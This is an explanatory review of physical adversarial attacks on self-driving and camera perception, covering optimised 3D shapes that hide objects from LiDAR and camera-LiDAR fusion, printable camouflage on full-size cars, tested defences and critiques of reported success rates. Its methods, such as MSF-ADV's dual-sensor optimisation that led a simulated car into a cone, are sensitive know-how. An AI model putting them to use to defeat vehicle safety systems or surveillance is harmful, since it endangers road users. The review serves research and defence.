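A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses in fixed directions and times how long each takes to return. A pulse that comes back after 100 nanoseconds has travelled about 30 m, so the surface it hit is about 15 m away. The distance and direction together give one 3D point. The Velodyne HDL-64E, used in most of these studies, has 64 rows of beams about 0.4 degrees apart. Roughly 20 rows hit a 1 m tall traffic cone at a distance of 7 m, but only about four hit it at 35 m.

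Paint does not change how long a LiDAR pulse takes to return, so Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, expected attacks designed for cameras to have little effect on LiDAR. Paint can change how much light returns, which the sensor records as the point's intensity, but much of this research ignores intensity. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, used versions of the detectors that do not use it, and Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, set it to zero for every point. Paint therefore has no effect in those tests, but a very dark or shiny surface might still affect detection on a road.

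To simulate the sensor, a program follows each pulse through the scene and checks which triangle of the mesh it hits. With the sensor at the origin, it solves

*t* · *r* = (1 − *a* − *b*) · *v*₀ + *a* · *v*₁ + *b* · *v*₂

where *r* is the direction of the pulse, *t* is the distance, and *v*₀, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the corners of the triangle. There is one equation for each of the three coordinates, which is enough to find *t*, *a* and *b*. The pulse hits the triangle if *t* is positive and none of the three weights is negative. If it hits several triangles, the nearest one counts.

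Suppose a pulse travels straight ahead and hits the centre of a triangle 10 m away, where each corner has a weight of one third. Moving one corner 3 cm further back moves the recorded point 1 cm further back, to 10.01 m. The program can therefore calculate how each corner affects each point, as a differentiable renderer does for pixels. Each point can only move along its own beam, so the optimiser can only produce point clouds that a real surface could cause.

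LiDAR-Adv, the method in the 2019 paper, takes the beam directions from a real scan of a road. It adds points where those beams would hit the new object and deletes the background points behind it.

### Giving the cells a gradient

Many LiDAR detectors divide the space around the car into cells and calculate a few values for each cell, such as the number of points and their average height, instead of processing the points one by one. This saves time but blocks the gradient, because moving a point by a millimetre usually leaves the count unchanged, and when the point crosses into the next cell, the count jumps by one.

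LiDAR-Adv deals with this by sharing each point among the eight nearest cells during optimisation. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, use the same approach in MSF-ADV, their attack on cameras and LiDAR together. If the cells are one unit wide, the share of the cell centred on (*u*ₘ, *v*ₘ, *w*ₘ) is

share = (1 − |*u* − *u*ₘ|) · (1 − |*v* − *v*ₘ|) · (1 − |*w* − *w*ₘ|)

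For example, a point at (0.8, 0.7, 0.1) lies inside the cell centred on (1, 1, 0). That cell's share is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, although the real detector would count the whole point there. An object optimised with such inaccurate counts may fail against the real system, so MSF-ADV replaces each distance, such as |*u* − *u*ₘ|, with

*d* = ½ + ½ · tanh( *μ* · ( |*u* − *u*ₘ| − ½ ) )

This value is close to 0 inside the cell and close to 1 outside it, and *μ* sets how sharply it changes at the boundary. In the example, the share becomes almost exactly 1.

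The program then calculates the other values from the shares. The number of points in a cell is the sum of their shares, and the average height is the average of the points' heights, weighted by their shares.

A sharper boundary makes the counts more accurate but leaves almost no gradient for points in the middle of a cell. The standard setting succeeded in all 20 scenes tested. Making the boundary ten times softer lowered the success rate to 75%, and making it ten times sharper lowered it to 60%.

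### An object that hides itself

LiDAR-Adv tries to hide an object from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo's LiDAR network estimates whether each cell belongs to an obstacle. Later steps group neighbouring cells into clusters and discard clusters with low confidence or very few points. The attack lowers the network's confidence in the cells the object occupies. As in MeshAdv, a Laplacian penalty keeps the surface smooth, and a second penalty limits how far the vertices move.

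The team started with cubes and tested each size in 45 combinations of position and direction. The gradient-based attack hid the 50 cm object in 32 cases and the 75 cm object in 23. A search that used only the detector's scores hid them in 28 and 16 cases, respectively. The larger object may have been harder to hide because it reflects more pulses.

Cao and colleagues optimised one shape for many positions and directions, 3D-printed it and drove a car with a LiDAR sensor past it. Apollo missed the printed object in all 36 frames and an ordinary box of the same size in 6 of 18, so the shape mattered. They optimised the shape against single frames and left out Apollo's tracking step, which combines several frames.

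### A rooftop object that hides the car beneath it

Tu and colleagues wanted an object that would hide any car carrying it, like luggage on a roof. They began with a flattened sphere up to 1.4 m wide and 1 m tall, and placed it on cars in KITTI, a public set of camera and LiDAR recordings from real roads. They optimised one shape for all 6,864 cars in the training set and tested it on another 6,544. Their loss is

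*L* = −Σ IoU(*b*, *b*\*) · log(1 − *s*)

where *s* is the score of box *b* and *b*\* is the true box. The sum covers every box with a score and an overlap above 0.1, so the attack pushes down all plausible boxes together. Boxes that fit the car well count more. A Laplacian penalty again keeps the surface smooth.

Their four detectors process the points differently. PIXOR records only whether each cell contains a point, while a second version records how densely the points fill it. PointPillars uses a small network to summarise the points in each vertical column, and PointRCNN works on the points directly. The table gives the success rate in per cent:

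| Detector under attack | Shape optimised against that detector | Shape optimised against PIXOR |
|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| PIXOR with density | 80.9 | 66.0 |
| PointPillars | 57.5 | 8.2 |
| PointRCNN | 32.3 | 20.1 |

PointRCNN proposes a box for every point it assigns to a car, and a nearby car has so many points that the attack can't suppress all its boxes. The attack's success rate was almost zero close to the sensor, where a missed car leaves the least time to brake.

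An attack counted as a success if the detector found the plain car but no longer drew a box that overlapped the true one by more than 0.7, seen from above. This standard is strict for the detector, because on a car 4.5 m long, a box of the right size fails if it is 80 cm too far forward. The figures in the table can therefore include displaced boxes as well as missed cars. The team also measured recall at other overlaps and found large drops.

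A plain sphere of the same size had little effect on the density version of PIXOR. Ordinary cargo had more effect on PIXOR itself. An unaltered couch hid the car in 23.3% of cases and an unaltered canoe in 26.9%. The team let the optimiser rotate each object freely, shift it by up to 10 cm and move its vertices by up to 3 cm. The rates reached 68.6% for the couch and 59.5% for the canoe, but only 23.3% for a chair. Because the optimiser changed position and shape together, these results don't show how much the changes in shape contributed.

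All these tests added simulated points to recorded scans. The team did not put a printed object on a real car.

### One shape for camera and LiDAR

MSF-ADV (MSF stands for multi-sensor fusion) is designed to make a self-driving car miss an object in its lane and drive into it. The attack is white-box, meaning the attacker knows the networks and how the system combines their results. The attacker can also record camera images and LiDAR scans of the chosen road beforehand, and then only has to place the object there. Because a single object targets both sensors, the attacker doesn't have to synchronize separate attacks on the camera and the LiDAR.

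The optimiser starts with the mesh of an ordinary object and solves

minimise over *S*′: E[ *L*(attack) + *λ* · *L*(shape) ], with no vertex moving more than *ε* along any axis

Here *S*′ is the altered object, and the average covers small rotations and different positions on the road. The attack loss is the sum of the camera network's and the LiDAR network's confidence that the object is present. The shape loss combines a Laplacian penalty with a term that stops the object from growing down into the road. Kato's renderer draws the object for the camera, and ray casting produces the object's LiDAR points. The program uses the measured positions of the two sensors on the car, so both views show the same object in the same place.

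Cao and colleagues tested a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car against four pairs of networks from Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system. They used 100 recorded KITTI scenes for each object and placed it 7 m ahead, the braking distance they give for 25 miles per hour. An attack succeeded only if both networks missed the object. The table shows these results beside the later tests:

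| Test | Object | Sensors | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 recorded scenes | Cone, bench or toy car | Simulated view of both | Detected in every scene | Missed in 91% to 100% |
| Drive past a printed object | 75 cm cube | Real LiDAR only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature road | Cone at 1:6.67 scale | Real camera and LiDAR | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed at 18 of 20 |
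| Miniature road, older LiDAR network | The same cone | Real camera and LiDAR | Detected at 16 of 20 positions | Missed at 17 of 20 |
| Driving simulator | Cone | Simulated camera and LiDAR | No crash in 100 runs | Crash in all 100 runs |

In the recorded scenes, the cone and bench evaded both networks every time, and the toy car did so in 91% to 97% of cases. Each vertex could move up to 2 cm along each axis, for a maximum displacement of 3.46 cm. The average was 3.3 to 3.5 cm, so the optimiser moved nearly every vertex as far as it could. With a limit of 0.5 cm, the cone still evaded them in 76% of scenes.

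Random dents of a similar average size succeeded in only 8% of scenes, and a gradient-free search succeeded in 9%. The random-dent control, which many studies of shape attacks omit, shows that the optimised shape caused nearly all of the effect.

The optimisation seems to have run separately for each scene, which suits an attacker who has already recorded the target road. A shape also has to keep working as the car approaches. At distances of 5 to 35 m, the cone succeeded in more than 95% of cases when the optimisation included varied positions, and about 80% when it didn't. The cars in this test stayed within 10 cm of the centre of the lane.

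The researchers also asked 105 people with driving experience about pictures of the cones. About 60% accepted the altered cone as a real traffic cone, the same share as for the ordinary one. Fewer accepted either of two ordinary cones with visible damage.

Despite the reported success rates, the physical evidence is limited. The printed cube evaded LiDAR on a real road, but that test used an older Apollo network and no camera. The team then lost access to the vehicle and built the miniature road to test both sensors. The cone stood at a scaled distance of 3 to 3.5 m, at most half the 7 m the team gives for braking. The miniature test shows that a real camera and a real LiDAR can both miss the cone, but not that they would miss it from far enough away to cause a crash.

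In a simulation of the whole approach, Apollo drove down a single lane at 30 km/h and stopped for the ordinary cone every time. Both networks missed the altered cone in every frame, and the car drove into it. The 100 runs used the same road and differed only slightly, so they show that the outcome was repeatable but not that it would be the same on other roads.

### Why a second sensor may not help

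Engineers often treat sensor fusion as a defence because they assume that at least one sensor will still detect the object. Fusion works well against paint, which has little effect on the distances LiDAR measures. It also works when the sensors fail for unrelated reasons. If the camera network and the LiDAR network each missed 5% of cones independently, both would miss the same cone only 0.25% of the time.

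MSF-ADV breaks the assumption because the same surface determines both the shading in the camera image and the points in the LiDAR scan. The optimiser searches for a shape that makes both networks fail. Apollo and Autoware run the networks separately and then combine their detections by fixed rules. If neither network detects the cone, the rules cannot recover it, whichever sensor they give more weight to.

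Cao and colleagues did not test systems that use a neural network to combine the sensors. Such systems can pick up weak evidence from both sensors before either has rejected the object. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested one of these systems, EPNet, with a rooftop object whose shape and colours they optimised. They compared it with Frustum PointNet, which first finds a car in the camera image and then searches for it in the matching part of the LiDAR scan.

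The object hid more than half of the cars from each system. For the easiest cars, average precision fell from nearly 96% to 22% for EPNet and from 91% to 29% for Frustum PointNet. Changing only the LiDAR points had much less effect on EPNet, probably because it could still use the picture. Changing only the picture worked well against both systems. Combining the sensors earlier helped against shape alone but did not protect EPNet once the attacker could also choose the colours. The team rendered the object digitally, so this result still needs a physical test.

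Cao and colleagues suggest adding cameras or LiDAR sensors in other positions, since a shape would then have to hide the object from very different angles at once. Radar could help for a similar reason. Neither addition guarantees detection, because an object's shape also affects radar, and the networks that process radar data can have their own weaknesses. The team tested none of these additions. A separate emergency brake that uses radar or ultrasound might also stop the car, but the simulated crashes did not include one.

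### Defences tested on these shapes

Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR on scans in which they had placed random shapes on car roofs. They also tried adversarial training, which updates the attacking shape along with the detector. They then optimised new shapes against each retrained detector, which is a fairer test than reusing the old ones. These are the attack's success rates in per cent:

| Training | Free shape | Couch | Canoe | Average precision on ordinary scans |
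|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.3 | 68.6 | 59.5 | 74.37 |
| Random rooftop shapes | 14.4 | 12.4 | 19.6 | 74.92 |
| Adversarial training | 10.8 | 5.6 | 18.7 | 73.97 |

Training on random shapes provided most of the protection without making the detector worse on ordinary cars. This suggests that PIXOR was vulnerable largely because its training data contained few cars with large objects on top. The defence also takes little computation, because producing the training data doesn't require running an attack.

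MSF-ADV was harder to stop. Cao and colleagues tried four ways of altering the sensor data before detection: reducing its precision, smoothing it, compressing the image and rebuilding the image with a neural network. Smoothing worked best, lowering the altered cone's success rate to 66% while the system still detected every ordinary cone. Retraining the camera network YOLOv3 with altered benches lowered the attack's success rate to 69%, but a shortened form of adversarial training lowered it only to 95%. They could not retrain Apollo's networks because Baidu had not released the training data.

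The 66% figure probably overstates how well the defence works, because the attacker did not adapt the cone to the smoothing. In other settings, attackers who adapted to such defences have overcome them.

### The 2025 reassessment

By 2025, it was hard to tell which of these attacks worked best. Cheng and colleagues point out that few teams had released their code or full set-ups, and that hardware differences made fair comparisons difficult. They published a common test procedure with code and used it to compare rooftop objects against five LiDAR detectors.

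They define attack success as the relative fall in average precision, so their percentages can't be compared with those of Tu and colleagues. For example, PointPillars had an average precision of 77.57% on plain cars. A success rate of 43.95% means the average precision fell to 43.5%, not that the detector missed 43.95% of the cars.

The table gives the results on KITTI in per cent. A box had to match the car's position, size and height to count as correct. The plain sphere is the shape before optimisation:

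| Detector | Plain sphere | Method of Tu and colleagues | Method of Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 26.29 | 36.25 | 43.95 |
| PointRCNN | 15.34 | 22.35 | 35.22 |
| PV-RCNN | 21.50 | 6.99 | 31.98 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.16 | 21.47 | 29.79 |
| SECOND | 9.62 | 12.66 | 17.45 |

The plain sphere produced between 37% and 67% of the new method's effect, and against PV-RCNN it did better than the older method's optimised shape. The sphere may work this well because any object on the roof can make the detector draw a box of the wrong height. When the team ignored height and compared the boxes from above, the sphere's effect was only 1% to 10%, while the new method's was 8% to 24%. Optimisation therefore matters more for hiding a car's position on the road than it appears to in the table.

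The team also tested the shapes on scans from CARLA without optimising them again. On these scans, the plain sphere was about as effective as the new shape against Voxel R-CNN and slightly more effective against PV-RCNN and SECOND. The new shape still did better than the older method's shape against all five detectors, by 2 to 11 points. In a simulated scene where a car cuts into the lane, PointPillars had an average precision of 0.61 for a plain car, 0.58 with the sphere and 0.33 with the new shape.

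Losses that lower the detector's score generally worked better than losses that push the box off the car. Against PointRCNN, the score-lowering losses achieved 32% to 38% and the box-pushing losses 24% to 32%, but against Voxel R-CNN every loss achieved about 30%. A loss that did both had no consistent advantage.

The team printed one object and showed that it also worked on a small car scanned by a real LiDAR sensor. They left physical tests out of the standard procedure because such tests are expensive and hard to repeat, so the methods are ranked by their results in simulation.

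### Pedestrians generated from text

In *OBJVANISH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for combinations of ordinary objects that stop LiDAR detectors from finding the person carrying them. In their first study, run in CARLA, six detectors found pedestrians 10% to 38% of the time when they carried objects such as boxes and umbrellas, compared with 76% to 96% for pedestrians without such objects. In one scene, changing only the intensity of the returned light lowered PointRCNN's detection rate from 89.6% to 73.6%, so studies that leave intensity out may miss its effect.

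One method describes a person with a verb, an object and a position, such as "holding", "an umbrella" and "on the head". A text-to-3D network turns the description into a figure made of soft ellipsoids, as in Gaussian splatting. The program then adds the figure to a LiDAR scan and runs the detector on the result.

Words have no gradient, because there is nothing halfway between "box" and "umbrella". The method therefore converts every possible description *i* into a grid of numbers *E*ᵢ and gives the generator a weighted mixture:

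*E* = Σ *w*ᵢ · *E*ᵢ

The weights *w*ᵢ have a gradient, so the optimiser can shift them towards descriptions that lower the detector's highest score. For physical tests, the team limited the choice to 13 real objects that people could carry, so they didn't have to print anything.

On a test field, people walked towards a parked vehicle fitted with a 128-beam LiDAR sensor, and one of them carried the chosen objects. The attack succeeded in 81.6% to 90.6% of cases, depending on the detector. It did better with a 32-beam sensor (90.6% to 96.2%) and worse when the person walked across the sensor's view (72.0% to 83.2%). An attack succeeded if the detector drew no box or one that overlapped the person by less than 0.1, a much stricter rule for the attacker than the one used for the rooftop object. However, the table of physical results does not include a miss rate for the same people without the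 objects.

Optimisation seems to account for only part of the effect. Averaged over the six detectors, randomly chosen descriptions succeeded in 71.0% of cases and optimised ones in 87.7%. In another simulated test, simply covering a pedestrian's torso with a cube succeeded in 80.4% of cases. These figures are at least as worrying for ordinary road safety as for deliberate attacks, because people carry large objects without trying to hide.

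### Metal shapes and X-ray screening

X-Adv (2023) applies the same principle to luggage screening, optimising the shape of metal objects so that a detector misses prohibited items in X-ray scans. An X-ray image depends on how much radiation passes through each part of an object, so the shape and thickness of metal affect the image whatever its colour.

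## From simulation to toy cars to full-size vehicles

A researcher can test a texture in thousands of simulated pictures, but testing it on a real car means printing it, cutting it to size, sticking it to curved panels and photographing the car. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PhyCamo*, call the printing and photographing the digital-to-physical transformation. They say it distorts colours and shapes, and that this is the main challenge for attacks that have to work from several directions.

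### Colours that a printer can't reproduce

A screen produces colours by adding red, green and blue light, whereas a printer mixes inks that absorb light. Printers can't match some of the brightest colours on a screen and print duller ones instead. The non-printability score (NPS) measures how far a texture's colours are from printable ones. Di and colleagues, who wrapped the Peugeot in printed film, define it as

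NPS = Σ min |*p* − *c*|

The sum covers every point *p* of the texture, and the minimum is over every colour *c* the printer can produce. The distance |*p* − *c*| is usually measured in Lab, a colour system with one coordinate for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Pairs of colours that are equally far apart in Lab look about equally different to people.

Suppose a bright green differs from the nearest printable green by 2, 10 and 11 on the three coordinates. The distance is √(4 + 100 + 121) = 15. If 1,000 points have this colour and the printer can reproduce the colours of all the other points, the score is 15,000. Doubling the texture's width and height raises the score to 60,000 without changing any colour, so the score is only useful for comparing textures with the same number of points.

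FPA, which can match a car to its background, uses a similar penalty during optimisation, so the optimiser can search for printable colours that still mislead the detector. Di and colleagues calculated the score only after transferring and enlarging their texture. Correcting colours that late can make the texture less effective at misleading the detector.

Even a score of zero doesn't guarantee an accurate print, because the formula assumes the printer reproduces every printable colour exactly. A printer that makes all reds slightly too dark would change the pattern without affecting the score. Athalye and colleagues dealt with this problem for their turtle by simulating random colour errors during optimisation.

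### Gloss, light and the camera

A glossy surface reflects light from its surroundings, which reduces the contrast of the pattern on it. Suppose two neighbouring squares reflect 20% and 60% of the light that falls on them, so one looks three times as bright as the other. If reflected sky adds another 40% to both, the values become 60% and 100%, and the brighter square is only 1.7 times as bright. Such reflections hid most of the FCA texture when a game engine rendered the whole car. Di and colleagues therefore chose a matte film, which reduces bright highlights in sunlight.

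The camera then alters the colours again. Most digital cameras measure only one of the three primary colours at each pixel and estimate the other two from neighbouring pixels. Their software also corrects for the colour of the light, removes noise, sharpens edges and compresses the file. Compression often stores colour at half the resolution in each direction, which merges the colours of four pixels into one. A pattern that alternates between red and green from pixel to pixel would lose most of its colour contrast. In dim light, the camera has to amplify the signal or expose for longer, which adds noise or blur.

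A texture can only be robust to these changes if the optimisation includes something like them. PhyCamo randomly changes the brightness of its training pictures. It also shrinks some of them and uses a diffusion model to fill in the space around the edges, so the car appears further away. These steps vary the light and distance with little effort, but they don't simulate ink, film or the camera's processing.

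### Fitting and enlarging the pattern

The Peugeot needed two further steps, because the texture came from a 3D model of another car and the earlier printed version was for a 1:24 model. To move each part of the pattern to the new car, Di and colleagues used

*u*(target) = *D* · *S* · *u*(source) + *t*

where *u* is a position on the UV map. *S* stretches the pattern horizontally and vertically by separate amounts, *D* turns or mirrors it, and *t* moves it into place. Each part, such as a door or the roof, has its own values, so the pattern no longer lines up where two parts meet.

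The team hid these seams with Poisson blending, which makes the edges match while keeping the differences between neighbouring points as close as possible to the original. For example, suppose a strip of four points has brightness 50, 60, 80 and 90, and the neighbouring panels require the ends to be 70 and 90. Poisson blending reduces the correction evenly from 20 at the first point to 0 at the last, which gives about 70, 73, 87 and 90. The seam disappears, but the colours inside the panel also shift away from those the optimiser chose.

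A detail 1 mm wide on a 1:24 model becomes 24 mm wide on a real car, and simply stretching the image would blur it. Di and colleagues stretched the image and then sharpened it with SwinIR, a neural network that adds plausible fine detail to enlarged pictures. SwinIR doesn't use any information about the detector, so the detail it adds may not help the attack and could even weaken it.

Losing fine detail matters mostly in close-up pictures. If a 4.5 m car spans 450 pixels, each pixel covers about 1 cm, and anything much smaller blends together. Colour shifts and the stretching of whole panels remain visible from much further away.

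### Why scale models are weak evidence

Most physical tests of vehicle camouflage have used scale models or toy cars, which avoids the cost of wrapping a real car. *RAUCA* and CNCA used 1:12 models, PAV-Camou a 1:20 model, and *R-PGA* and FPA 1:24 models, while DAS and FCA used toy cars. Unlike simulation, these tests include a real printer and a real camera.

A scale model also reproduces the geometry well. With the same lens, a 1:24 car 1 m away fills as much of the picture as a full-size car 24 m away. But the model may stand on a table under a lamp, its windows and wheels have less detail, and its wrap fits on a few printed sheets. The background is often out of scale too, since the texture of a real road and blades of grass are far too large for the model.

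Small samples are another weakness of physical tests, whatever the size of the object. Hingun (2023), in *REAP*, a benchmark for adversarial patches, points out that these tests usually include too few examples to support statistical conclusions. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that small changes in a scene could greatly affect an attack's success. It recommends also reporting how the detector performs in the same setting without the attack, which for a car means photographing it in ordinary paint.

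### The full-size Peugeot

Di and colleagues took 394 photographs of the Peugeot 307, some with the car plain and some with it wrapped. They parked it outdoors with its front facing north, south, east and west in turn. For each direction, they walked around it at two distances, and they also took pictures from a rooftop about two storeys up.

They tested six detectors that had learned from COCO, without any further training, at a confidence threshold of 0.25. The texture had been optimised against YOLOv3, which was not among the six. The results are in per cent:

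| Detector | Miss rate, plain | Miss rate, wrapped | AP50, plain | AP50, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.87 | 17.00 | 98.80 | 94.06 |
| YOLOv8 | 4.66 | 10.50 | 98.67 | 95.93 |
| YOLO11 | 4.39 | 7.35 | 99.04 | 97.21 |
| SSD | 14.10 | 12.70 | 99.50 | 98.50 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.60 | 10.40 | 97.40 | 92.00 |
| RT-DETR | 0.00 | 2.50 | 99.50 | 98.43 |

YOLOv5, the most affected detector, still found the wrapped car in 83% of cases. If about half of the photographs show the wrapped car, the rise in YOLOv5's miss rate amounts to 26 photographs, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The rise is only about six photographs for YOLO11 and about five for RT-DETR, so neither is firm evidence that the camouflage worked.

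The two sets of photographs may also have differed in difficulty. Di and colleagues report a stricter form of average precision, averaged over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. By this measure, RT-DETR did better on the wrapped car than on the plain one (90.72% against 88.30%), and so did YOLOv8, by about half a point. There is no obvious reason why camouflage would help a detector draw a more accurate box, so a small difference in light, distance or camera position is a more likely explanation, especially as the two sets were taken a week apart.

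### Simulation, model and real car compared

The team also compared the Peugeot with simulated pictures and with a scale model that Cai and others had tested in a laboratory for an earlier paper. Each cell shows the miss rate in per cent for the plain car, then for the camouflaged one:

| Setting | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 28.78 → 59.50 | 29.20 → 63.20 | 13.09 → 63.27 |
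| Scale model | 31.56 → 19.84 | 39.66 → 47.29 | 32.78 → 62.78 |
| Peugeot | 3.87 → 17.00 | 4.66 → 10.50 | 0.00 → 2.50 |

Di and colleagues say that the attack was about 60% weaker on the real Peugeot than in simulation. That figure is for YOLOv5, whose miss rate rose by 31 percentage points in simulation and 13 on the real car. By the same calculation, the attack was 83% weaker against YOLOv8 and 95% weaker against RT-DETR.

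They also describe the effect as declining step by step from simulation to model car to real car. This fits RT-DETR but not YOLOv5, which missed the camouflaged model car less often than the plain one. The camouflage still affected YOLOv5, whose precision on the model car fell from 97.40% to 45.13%. If each photograph shows one car and both measures use the same threshold, 100 photographs of the plain model car would produce about 68 correct boxes and 2 false ones, while 100 of the camouflaged one would produce about 80 correct boxes and 97 false ones. The pattern therefore seems to have produced many extra boxes on the model car without hiding it.

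The RT-DETR results show most clearly that tests on scale models can overstate an attack's strength. The camouflage raised the detector's miss rate by 30 points on the scale model but by only 2.5 on the full-size Peugeot.

### Why the effect was smaller

Part of the gap probably comes from the pictures themselves. In simulation, YOLOv5 missed 28.78% of the plain cars, which suggests that many others scored only just above the threshold, where a small drop is enough to hide a car. In one photograph of the Peugeot, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.74 and the car was still detected, but the same drop would have hidden a car that started at 0.40. The simulated and real results can therefore differ even if the texture lowers the scores equally in both.

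Di and colleagues suggest several other causes: the transfer to another car, the enlargement, the light, the printing and the detectors' robustness. A newer design can't by itself explain why the attack almost disappeared for RT-DETR on the real car, because in simulation the same texture worked even better against YOLOv8 and RT-DETR than against YOLOv5. The detectors' age may still play a part, since the miss rate on the real car rose most for YOLOv5 and least for YOLO11, the newest of the three YOLO models.

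The transfer to another car is harder to assess. Lier (2024) notes that attacks on detectors can be sensitive to the object's type, orientation, position and scale, but *ACTIVE* lost little effectiveness when Suryanto et al. moved it to new cars in simulation. *ACTIVE*'s small repeating pattern didn't have to match particular panels, whereas the Peugeot's texture had to be cut, stretched and blended.

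Two more tests would have narrowed down the cause. Rendering the transferred texture on a 3D model of the Peugeot would have shown how much effectiveness the attack lost before printing. If the attack still worked well on the model, the loss must have come from the print, the light, the camera or the choice of photographs. Wrapping the car in random colours would have shown how much of the 13-point rise for YOLOv5 came from the optimised pattern rather than from unusual paint.

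In the experiment, one texture made for another car and an older detector was much less effective on a real Peugeot. A texture optimised for the Peugeot against a current detector might do better.

### In the evening and from a drone

Di and colleagues took another 200 photographs of the wrapped car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 missed it in 7.6% of cases, Faster R-CNN in 0.5% and SSD in none. The team concludes that dim light weakens the camouflage because the camera records less of its fine detail, and the detector then relies on the car's outline, wheels and windows.

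The numbers don't support this conclusion very well, because the plain car wasn't photographed in the evening. By day, SSD missed the plain Peugeot in 14.10% of cases. If the evening light had only cancelled out the camouflage, SSD's miss rate should have returned to about 14%, but it fell to zero. Faster R-CNN shows the same pattern. The evening pictures must have been easier for these detectors for some other reason, such as the distance or the viewing angle.

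Tests on model cars also gave conflicting results in dim light. The *R-PGA* texture was clearly weaker in low light than in normal light, but AP50 against *RAUCA* was lower at night than its average over all conditions.

The drone test consisted of 26 overhead photographs of the wrapped car. YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN labelled it a "snowboard" and a "bottle", while YOLOv9 and DETR labelled it a "cell phone". Di and colleagues think the camouflage is stronger from above because the roof fills most of the view and the wheels and grille are hidden.

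That is plausible, and FCA also worked better from above in simulation. But the team doesn't report a miss rate for the 26 photographs or any results for the plain car from the same height. Steep views of ordinary cars caused problems for the detectors in the PAV-Camou tests, so some of the strange labels might have appeared without the wrap.

### Other full-size cars

Di and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to measure full-coverage camouflage on a real vehicle. Huang and colleagues had already tested UPC on a real Volvo and Volkswagen in 2019, but not with a single texture designed to cover the whole body. Their attack succeeded in 91 of 120 photographs, a far better result than the one on the Peugeot. Their test was easier in one way, because the photographs covered a narrower range of angles.

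The wrapped Audi, which a six-camera system missed, is another full-size example. The three experiments differ too much to compare their success rates, but the Volvo, the Volkswagen and the Audi show that the weak result on the Peugeot does not apply to all full-size cars.

### A patterned Toyota and roadside cameras

In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen and Donut Media, a company that makes videos about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a pattern he had designed and drove it past a roadside camera at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas. The camera came from Flock Safety, whose systems read number plates and record details such as a vehicle's make, colour and stickers.

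Swearingen's project, noRecognition, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), the program tests a pattern on detection software, changes it if the software still recognises the object, and tries again. Swearingen told reporters that he had run about 31 million tests and defeated all 11 open-source algorithms he tried. He said of the drive past the camera, "We proved it was effective."

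Early reports said that the camera recorded the car but did not classify it as one. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) warned that this was a single test and that the video had not yet been released. The video later showed a weaker result. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera still detected the Yaris with its whole body wrapped, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

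The plain car had scored above 90%. Swearingen says that the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence that it has detected a vehicle is at least 75%. If he is right, this test was much easier to pass than the one on the Peugeot, where the score had to fall below 25%. A score of 74%, which counted as a failed attack on the Peugeot, would be a narrow success here, although scores from different detectors aren't directly comparable.

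Covering the windows also makes it harder to tell what lowered the score. Windows help a detector recognise a car, so plain black film over the same areas might have lowered it too. Neither article mentions such a test or gives the number of passes, which would be needed to calculate a miss rate.

The project's published figures don't fill this gap because, as Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports, they come from digital tests with simulated printing and photography and full access to the detectors' weights. The best result against a detector taken from a real camera was 148 misses in 240 tests, or 61.7%. Against YOLOv5, the figure was 90%. No single pattern had beaten all 11 systems, and Swearingen had not published the Flock camera's alert logs.

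Those two percentages probably don't apply to cars. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog post about the project, attributes them to patterned clothing on simulated people. According to the post, the project also tests a solid black garment of the same size as a control and subtracts its miss rate from the pattern's. If the detector misses a person 10% of the time in black and 65% of the time in the pattern, the project counts only the difference of 55 percentage points as the pattern's effect. A similar control for the Yaris would show how much the design itself contributed.

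Independent researchers would find it hard to run that test on the best designs. According to Fast Company Middle East, the project keeps its strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their detectors on them. This may keep the patterns useful for longer.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

Russian forces have painted bold stripes on military trucks in occupied parts of Ukraine, where Ukrainian drones attack supply vehicles far behind the front. Experts told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the stripes are meant to confuse the drones' AI systems. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint makes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the system learned from.

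Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, said more conditionally that the stripes would affect a detector if its training images did not include such patterns. Neither expert reported a test, and RFE/RL gives no detection rates for striped or ordinary trucks. There is also no evidence that anyone designed the stripes by testing them against a detector, so they appear to be an unfamiliar paint pattern rather than adversarial camouflage in the sense used here.

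An arbitrary paint pattern may work against one detector and hardly affect another. In the simulated tests of *ACTIVE*, random colours alone had a large effect on Deformable DETR but only a small one on YOLOv7. Optimising the pattern should make success more likely against a known detector, but the painter would need access to that detector or a similar one.

A fair test of the trucks would compare ordinary paint, arbitrary stripes and optimised stripes on the same vehicle, from the same heights and distances. Including the arbitrary stripes would separate the effect of unfamiliar paint from the benefit of optimisation.

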